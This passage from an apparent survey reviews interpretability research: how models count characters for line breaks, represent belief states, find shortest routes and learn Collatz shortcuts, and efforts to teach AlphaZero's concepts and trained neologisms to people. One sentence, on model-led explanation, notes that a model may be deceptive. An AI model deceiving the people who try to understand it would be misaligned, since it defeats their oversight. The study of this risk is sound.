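Attribution graphs show what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words, because the copy takes its attention weights from the original model. In induction, for example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and Claude predicts "Sally" after a later "Aunt". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show the match between the two "Aunts". It would also miss an unfamiliar way of choosing where to attend. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also leaves out how attention is chosen and calls it a separate, harder problem.

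Some researchers have started to fill the gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, and adds these pairs to the graphs. VPD divides the attention matrices into parts, as it does the model's other matrices. In the four-layer model, one pair of parts made several heads attend to recent words, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated that attention in all of them. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of this mechanism.

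It's also unclear how far an analysis of one prompt applies to others. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Yavuz's groups of neurons worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions with the same structure. When Bushnaq's team changed "princess" to "prince", 95 of the 150 parts reappeared in the same positions. The simple six-part account for the prince contained parts that weren't very specific to men, and with only those parts the model predicted "his" even for the princess. This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something contradicts it, which neither prompt would have revealed alone.

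One answer is to study the fixed connections between features instead of their effects on one prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have strong connections even though they are never active together. Ameisen's team reduced this problem for addition by including only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, the features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8 both fed into features for answers ending in 5, so the circuit behind 36 + 59 belonged to a more general method. But addition is unusually convenient because researchers can list every question in advance, which they can't do for tasks such as choosing a pronoun or writing a poem.

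## Unfamiliar methods found outside arithmetic

Line breaking is nearly as convenient to study as addition, because a program can rewrap any text to any width and record the correct position of every break. Language models also encounter the task in training, since emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

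A person writing by hand can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length. One of the test texts has at most 50 characters per line. Its last line has reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, counting the space before it, so the model should start a new line. This decision requires the number of characters so far, the line width, the room left and the length of the next word. A typist might use the same four quantities, but the model represents and compares them in an unusual way.

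### Line lengths on curves

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve in six dimensions. This is more complicated than a straight line, which would be the simplest way to store a count, although a linear probe can still read the count very accurately early in the model ($R^2$ = 0.985). Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping pieces. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

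The curve lets an attention head compare the count with the line's width. The head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. If both quantities were positions on a straight line, the head could only multiply them. A line of text with 42 of its 50 characters filled would score 42 × 50 = 2,100, and one with 60 of 100 filled would score 6,000, although it has far more room left. On a circle, the score depends on the angle between the two positions, so it can depend only on how much room is left.

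Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Suppose a model places each count on two circles, at 2° per character on one and 12° per character on the other, and does the same with widths. A head turns the count forward by eight characters and then compares it with the width. If $r$ characters are left, the score is

$$\cos\big(2°(r-8)\big) + \cos\big(12°(r-8)\big)$$

This reaches its maximum of 2 when eight characters are left, whether the line has 42 of 50 characters filled or 92 of 100. The table also shows a head that turns the count forward by 14 characters.

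| Characters left | Score, turning by 8 | Score, turning by 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| 11 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 14 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 38 | 1.50 | 0.98 |

With only the head that turns by 8, the model couldn't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 11, but the other head separates them. The high score at 38 is a false match that appears because the faster circle has completed a full turn.

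Haiku has several heads that work like this, which the researchers call boundary heads. Before a boundary head transforms them, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but others in the same layer have different offsets, which resolve the ambiguity. Haiku's curve has echoes too, but the step that turns scores into attention weights suppresses them. Sine and cosine waves describe the curve almost as well as any directions could, though it isn't exactly a set of circles.

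Later in the model, the room left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Many attention heads contribute to the character count. Each of the important heads in the first layer roughly estimates the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, then corrects the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers raise this to 0.97.

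The causal evidence is strong. Removing the six dimensions of the curve did much more harm at line breaks than anywhere else. Within those six dimensions alone, replacing the representation of a count of 42 with the average representation of another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The team also used its account to find a new mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@", where a count might need to restart. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary sentence about aluminum, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like pieces of code.

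Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with only probes and patching, and failed. They didn't know that they had to separate the count from the line's width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They later found clues in dictionary features and attribution graphs. Even then, they could tell only that dozens of features had something to do with line breaks, until they tested the features on artificial texts of known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, found that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

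### Probabilities laid out in a triangle

The characters in a line determine its length exactly, but a model often has to infer other things from incomplete evidence in the text. Imagine a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.15 each. It then prints the letter of its new state with probability 0.6 or one of the other two letters, with probability 0.2 each. The task is to predict the next letter from only the letters printed so far.

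Most people would look for runs of the same letter. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each state and update all three with Bayes' rule after every letter. If $\eta$ is the row of probabilities and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the chance that the machine moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and prints $x$, the new probabilities are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes them add up to 1. Starting from one third each, the observer moves to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after an A. If a B follows, the probabilities become (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

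Researchers call these probabilities a belief state. Since they add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Plotting the points for every possible sequence of letters can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on letters generated by a machine of this kind. They used regression to find the plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activations that best matched the belief states, and the fractal appeared there. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal by itself.

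They also tested a process that prints two random bits and then a third bit showing whether the two differ. In this process, different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network therefore represents more than is needed to predict the next bit, although the evidence is only correlational.

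Bayes' rule takes the letters one at a time, and each update builds on the last. Attention handles all the earlier letters in parallel, so a one-layer transformer can't follow the rule directly. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention instead adds up a separate correction for each letter. In the machine above, each correction shrinks to 55% of its size with every step into the past. After an A and a B, this gives about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), which is close to the exact answer. Across all sequences, these sums form a different fractal from the exact answers, and the MLP then reshapes it into nearly the right one.

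This theory also made a prediction that could easily have failed. If a machine is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either of the others, the corrections should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so the network should need a second head to produce this pattern. Networks with one head did perform worse on such machines, and networks with two heads learned the predicted pattern.

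*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same geometry in pretrained language models. The researchers gave six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden machines. They designed 30 of the machines themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99.

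For the last ten letters of the prompt, the team then changed the part of the activations that held the belief state. The models' predictions moved to fit the new belief state, most reliably when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state instead didn't bring the predictions closer to the target.

However, Balcells and colleagues couldn't show that the extra information in a belief state affects later predictions. A belief state fixes the probabilities for the next letter, so changing one also changes the other. The models' predictions were also less impressive than their activations. On a typical machine, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

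There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of large pretrained models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Several features can also form a convincing triangle just by covering different ranges of one ordinary variable, as Haiku's ten features cover its count.

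A model reading real text would also have to track many hidden things at once. For ten independent three-state machines, a full belief state needs 59,049 probabilities, one for each combination of states. Ten separate belief states need only 20 numbers, because in each the third probability follows from the other two. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers keep the beliefs separate, in perpendicular parts of the activations. In November, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reported a causal test of this idea with agents that influence one another. Patching the network's belief about one agent at a time produced predictions close to those Bayes' rule gives for the patched beliefs.

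### Routes from vibrations

A graph is a set of points joined by links, and finding the shortest route between two points is a standard problem in computer science. People usually trace a few routes by eye and compare them. Programmers often use Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start and records the shortest distance to each point it reaches.

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers on graphs with up to ten points and found no sign of a shortest-path algorithm like Dijkstra's. The networks seemed to give each link a position in their activations, with links that were close in the graph also close there. They then followed whichever link was closest to the destination.

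Mathematicians have a way to compute such positions. Make a new graph with one point for each link of the old one, and join two of these points if the links share an end. This is the line graph. Let $A$ be the table of which of its points are joined, and $D$ the table with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal. The normalised Laplacian is

$$\bar{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvectors of the matrix are patterns that it only stretches or shrinks. The slowest-varying ones give neighbouring points similar values, so they can serve as coordinates. Placing the points by these coordinates is called spectral embedding.

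One example is a ring road with six towns, numbered in order. The line graph is also a ring of six, and its two slowest patterns are a sine and a cosine, so the six roads end up 60° apart on a circle. To go from town 1 to town 3, the method compares the roads at town 1 with the roads at town 3. Road 1–2 is 60° from road 2–3, the nearest road at town 3, while road 6–1 is 120° from it. The method therefore picks road 1–2. At town 2, it picks road 2–3, which leads to town 3.

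One of the networks had an attention head that picked out the links at the current point and another that picked out those at the destination. Distances between its link representations correlated at 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding. Cohen and colleagues turned this method into an ordinary program, which found a shortest route in 99.32% of test cases. The network's accuracy was 99.42%.

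These nearly equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, since any two good methods would score close to 100%. The program needed only one eigenvector for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers added more for the rest, but there is no evidence that the network also varies the number. Any embedding that keeps neighbouring links together would also correlate somewhat with the spectral one.

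The researchers predicted that a network would fail if its activations had fewer dimensions than the number of links in the largest graph, which is 45 for ten points. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 links. This fits the account, but a smaller network might fail for many reasons. The evidence still lacks a test that moves a link's representation and checks whether the route changes.

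### Sorting numbers by their binary endings

The Collatz sequence halves an even number and replaces an odd number $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers to take many of these steps at once. Given an odd number, the network had to give the result of applying the odd rule until the number was even, then halving until it was odd again. Starting from 7, the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13. A person would take the steps one by one and check each time whether the number is odd.

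The networks instead learned numbers in groups that share the same ending in binary, even when they read and wrote the numbers in base 11. The researchers trained one network for each number base from 2 to 57, and accuracy rose in sudden jumps to the same few levels, such as 25%, 37% and 55%. Each jump came when a network learned to handle all the numbers in another group. These numbers need the same formula because their shared ending determines how many times each rule applies.

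| Binary ending | Formula | Example | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | $(3n+1)/4$ | 9 → 7 | 25% |
| 1011 | $(9n+5)/8$ | 11 → 13 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | $(3n+1)/8$ | 13 → 5 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | $(27n+19)/16$ | 7 → 13 | 6.25% |

The network for base 3 learned only the first row, and the one for base 11 learned the first two. The networks for eight other bases learned only the first four. The best networks, for bases 24 and 32, learned many more rows and reached 99.7% accuracy.

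The mistakes support this account. When a number needed more repetitions than a network had learned, the network usually gave the answer for the most repetitions it had learned. For example, the odd rule turns 53 into 80, and four halvings then give 5. The base-27 network had learned at most three halvings for numbers like this, so the pattern predicts an answer of 10. About three quarters of its errors were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4 or another power of two.

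This accounts very well for the networks' answers. Charton and Narayanan say it also fully accounts for the algorithms the networks learned, but they never looked inside the networks, and several procedures could give the same answers. They call it a mystery how a network that reads numbers in an odd base can recognise binary endings. When they trained transformers to convert numbers from one base to another, only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2. Odd-base networks that were asked only for the number of repetitions gave the same answer every time.

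### Known mathematics and new methods

Bayes' rule is the clearest case of known mathematics that people seldom calculate in their heads. The small networks approximate it in a less standard way, by adding separate corrections and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. The route-finding method is the best candidate for a new algorithm. Researchers had already used spectral embeddings, which are well known, to find routes, but Cohen and colleagues know of no earlier method that uses the line graph.

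The formulas for the Collatz sequence follow from a little algebra. Surprisingly, a number's binary ending also indicates how many halvings it needs. Charton and Narayanan proved this after seeing how their networks learned. The binary patterns in their theorem had appeared in earlier work on the sequence.

Haiku breaks lines by combining familiar quantities with rotations, which people don't use when they fit words on a line. The method may be more similar to how brains represent space. Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's counting features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and its boundary features to cells that fire at a certain distance from a wall.

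| Case | Kind of model | What led researchers to the method | Interventions on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | Pretrained | Features found without labels, then attribution graphs | Yes |
| Belief states | Small networks, then pretrained models | A theory that predicted the shape in advance | Yes, in both kinds |
| Shortest routes | Small networks | Attention patterns and a guess from graph theory | None |
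| Collatz | Small networks | Patterns in right and wrong answers | None |

In three of the four cases, the researchers recognised the method by comparing the network with mathematics they already knew. Shai and colleagues knew which fractal to look for before they trained anything. Cohen and colleagues looked for existing ways of placing links in graph theory and tried the most obvious one. Charton and Narayanan could sort numbers by their remainders because number theorists do that routinely.

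The study of line-breaking is the exception, since the team began without knowing which quantities to look for. But the quantities they found were familiar ones, namely a count, a width, the space left over and the length of a word. To confirm what each feature did, the researchers needed texts that varied these quantities one at a time, and nobody could have written such texts for a quantity that people have no concept of.

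## Testing whether people can learn what was found

When a search finds a concept that a model uses and nobody can describe, researchers can find out whether people can learn it by trying to teach it.

Only one study seems to have both extracted concepts from an AI system and taught them to people, and that system was AlphaZero, a chess program, not a language model. Schut and colleagues first described the work in 2023. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) added the players' raw scores.

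### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search follows promising moves several steps ahead and compares where they lead. To find the ideas behind whole plans, Schut's team compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had considered and rated clearly worse.

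Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ its activations at the same step of a rejected line. A concept is then a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the vector's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. (In practice the chosen line has to win by some minimum gap, because otherwise a vector of zeros would meet every condition.)

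In a layer with only three numbers, the chosen line might give (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 2, 1), while the rejected line gives (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 3, 1). If the minimum gap is 1, the solution is $v$ = (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line at 1.5 and 2 and the rejected one at 0.5 and 1. The first number alone separates the two lines, so the other two entries of the vector are zero. The team used several rejected lines for each plan, including some that branched off a move or two later, which makes a direction less likely to fit by chance.

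They checked the method on concepts people already have. On new positions, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece and 92% of the time for textbook strategic themes. Adding a theme's vector to the activations also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. So the vectors can capture something the program uses, although the puzzle test covered only the human themes.

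To find less familiar concepts, the team looked for positions in AlphaZero's own games where the final program and a version 75 rating points weaker preferred different moves. The differences came from things AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

### Filtering for teachable and new

Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching. Some represented familiar concepts and others applied to only one position, so the team used two filters.

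The researchers first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much copying AlphaZero would help regardless of the concept. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more.

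This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Both papers report that figure with the rule for choosing the student, so some concepts may have been removed because no version was weak enough on them to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned (its rank). In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, with a rank of 728 compared with 730 for the human games. This suggested that layer 19 was a good place to look for novel concepts.

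They then asked which set of games could better reconstruct each concept. If $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ are $k$ basis directions from the human games and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ are $k$ from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error of the best reconstruction from human games, and the second is the error of the best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if the score was positive for every $k$ the researchers tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

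The novelty filter is not very strict. A candidate passes if the human games do even slightly worse than AlphaZero's, and the candidates came from AlphaZero's games to begin with. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares the positions that players reach, not what they understand. Grandmasters could know an idea well and still rarely get to play it because their opponents anticipate it.

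The teachability filter has a different drawback, since it removes the concepts most likely to be untranslatable. Passing the filter shows only that an earlier version of the same program can learn a concept, and that version has the same architecture and has already learned much of what the final version has. The study could therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

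### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and two hours on a second set that tested the same concepts. Each player's sets covered three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

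| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. All four improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to get better or worse. But much of the gain comes from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could easily be due to chance. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

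The main weakness is that neither paper describes a comparison group of people, and adding more players wouldn't fix that. After an hour with AlphaZero's lines, a grandmaster knows that the answers tend to be slow, odd-looking moves, and could score better by looking for such moves without having learned any particular concept. The team concedes this, but argues that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but it's a pity the people had no comparison group when the student networks did. Half of the players could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before taking the same final test.

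### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of a concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In the first of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king. This matters in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then keeps developing pieces, because White is better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't.

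In another puzzle from the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance beside its own king. The grandmaster called this advance "not natural" after seeing the line. In the final test, the same player found a bishop move that forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White starts playing on the other side of the board.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, with some tactics to exploit weaknesses. They admit that it isn't obvious what the positions have in common. Their description fits a lot of good chess, so it's hard to say whether the grandmaster learned this concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. The score is also weak evidence of learning. Before the lesson, the four players matched AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time, and a player who continued at that rate would get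 at least two out of four right about 26% of the time.

Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn push on the kingside, but missed a fine queen move that followed. In the final phase, the grandmaster considered the right answer, advancing the a-pawn, but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra pawn. AlphaZero's lines advance the a-pawn anyway, because the rook is badly placed and the advance weakens Black's pawns. The team concludes that this player didn't learn the concept, and suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

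A failure like this is weak evidence that a concept is beyond people, because a player can miss AlphaZero's move for other reasons. Some of its moves depend on a long calculation, so a player might understand the idea and still be unable to check that it works. In one puzzle, the grandmaster said they would have worried about keeping the queens on the board, but AlphaZero had found a tactical defence several moves ahead. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the sequences that engines recommend are often longer than most players can handle.

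AlphaZero's objective also differs from a human player's. In one drawn position, it forces the draw at once because it assumes perfect play, which makes all drawing moves equal. The grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves, because any other would have given a human opponent a chance to go wrong. Choosing another move would count as a mistake, even though the grandmaster understood the position very well.

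### New ideas or old ones in new proportions

Every element of these plans was already known. Grandmasters provoke pawn weaknesses and occasionally sacrifice queens. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from the program's activations, although it was not trained on human games.

AlphaZero and human players give different weight to the same chess ideas. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules still influence what a master considers first. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and king safety, and more to space and active pieces. It also switches play more readily from one side of the board to the other. Schut and colleagues think its lack of human habits explains much of the difference. A new use of old ideas still counts as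 machine knowledge by their definition, but people should find it easier to learn than an entirely new concept.

The team also drew a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human ones. It links the learned concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but this is limited evidence of a connection because the graph contains 29% of all possible links.

People can also learn from a program's moves without access to its activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and others, which found that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies.

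### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need names for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that with language models, people will need new words. They treat interpretability as a communication problem, and point out that people usually coin a word for something they need to discuss often.

A useful word must be neither too narrow nor too broad. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a particular table would be too narrow, and "thing" is too broad because it covers almost everything. "Doomscroll" is about right. By the same standard, a complete circuit diagram of a model is too detailed to talk about, and a benchmark score isn't detailed enough.

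They consider the objection that the differences will disappear by themselves as models improve. They reply that a machine better than people at some task must know something that people don't, so the gap should widen. That doesn't follow, because a machine can also win by calculating more, as AlphaZero sometimes does. They also acknowledge that having a word for a concept lets people refer to it without necessarily understanding it, and that people can understand it only if it is close enough to what they already know.

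### Training a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary as a single token and attached the request "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions. They then trained only the word's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token.

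Each training example has a question $x$, an answer $y_c$ that shows the concept and an answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Let $r(y)$ be how much likelier an answer has become since training began:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training then makes this quantity small:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c) - r(y_r)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term rewards the word for making the right kind of answer more likely relative to the other kind, and the second rewards it for making the right kind more likely in absolute terms.

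The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. The model could often describe the word, even though nothing in the training data described it. For example, when asked about a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can make up a plausible definition, so the team tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how much of the distance it covered between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

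$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{usual score}}{\text{training score} - \text{usual score}}$$

They ran this test on the new words, on synonyms that the model offered, and on longer descriptions.

| Trained on | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
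| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions do well, but they don't come from Gemma alone. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. The researchers suspect that for the word trained on "like", Gemini may have based the instruction on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than on how Gemma described the word.

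A description can also score well by producing the same result in a different way. The description for wrong answers tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters. This makes the answers wrong, and the description outscored the word it was supposed to explain. To show that a description captures a concept, researchers would need to compare several effects.

### Synonyms that only a machine would offer

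The best-known result came from an early experiment in which the team trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One synonym was "lack", which looked like a failure, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that asking Gemma directly for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

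Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Others include "unrivaled", which covers 25% of the distance to flattery, and "tiny", which covers 24% of the distance to wrong answers. Some odd words have no effect; "record", for example, did not shorten replies.

Some of these oddities may come from how the team initialized the new words. They started each new word's embedding at the embedding of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the word trained on "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect. Those for the word trained on short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Both lists look more like synonyms of the starting word than of the concept. But an "exact" answer might well be a short one, so the substitution test can't always show whether a synonym reflects the starting word or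 the concept.

Even "lack" is no stranger than slang. People don't normally use the word to mean brevity, but anyone can learn this use from one sentence of explanation, and brevity is an ordinary concept.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a follow-up to the work by Hewitt's team, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The words covered 95.5% and 69.2% of the distance to the intended behavior, respectively. When asked to describe the second word, the model produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were garbled attempts to write the new word itself, which Hewitt's team had blocked their model from doing and they had not. If so, the invented words are not evidence of an alien concept.

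The follow-up also casts doubt on how much these new tokens behave like real words. When the prompt contained both tokens, the answers were still fairly short, but the second token's effect fell to 23.4%.

### A concept defined by another model

People chose all of the concepts so far and knew what they were. Hewitt's team came closer to a concept that people don't have when they trained a word on answers to which a Gemini model gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. Nobody has a name for what these answers share, and it may be a mixture of many things.

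They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. Asked for a "likely" answer, Gemma produced one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. Asked for all three properties at once, it scored 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with examples, on an average that punishes failure at any one of them. Part of the trick is brevity, since short answers were often likely ones too. But when Gemma had to be both likely and numerical, only 4% of its answers were short, so it hadn't simply learned to treat the two words as the same. (It also managed to be likely only 24% of the time.)

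This shows that a model can learn a concept that its teachers can't describe, but not that a person could. Throughout this work, the model does the learning, and the concept comes from a set of examples rather than from something researchers found inside the model.

In principle, the method could also work in reverse, starting from a feature that has no name. A team could collect answers that activate the feature, train a new word on them and ask the model to explain the word. The concept would then have its own word, whereas the Jacobian lens can show only words already in the vocabulary. But nobody yet knows when self-verbalization works, according to Hewitt's summary, and it may work less well when particular words don't reveal the concept, which is the situation that matters most for unfamiliar concepts.

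A description that passes the substitution test may also mean nothing to a person, as "lack" did at first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar problem with descriptions that a second network uses to rebuild an activation. Such a description can identify the right internal state while being wrong about what that state does, just as you can pick someone out of a crowd by their shirt without learning anything else about them. The substitution test is better in this respect because it measures an effect, but in both cases a machine reads the description.

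### Teaching people what a language model knows

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model itself should do the teaching. In a long conversation, it would work out what the user already understands and adapt its explanations. They admit that this depends on the model's cooperation, so it is poorly suited to high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive. It would also be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method.

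Nobody appears to have published a study that extracts a concept from a language model and teaches it to people. The nearest attempt in 2026 is again about chess. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose ideas that might explain why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each idea is a short program that returns yes or no for any position.

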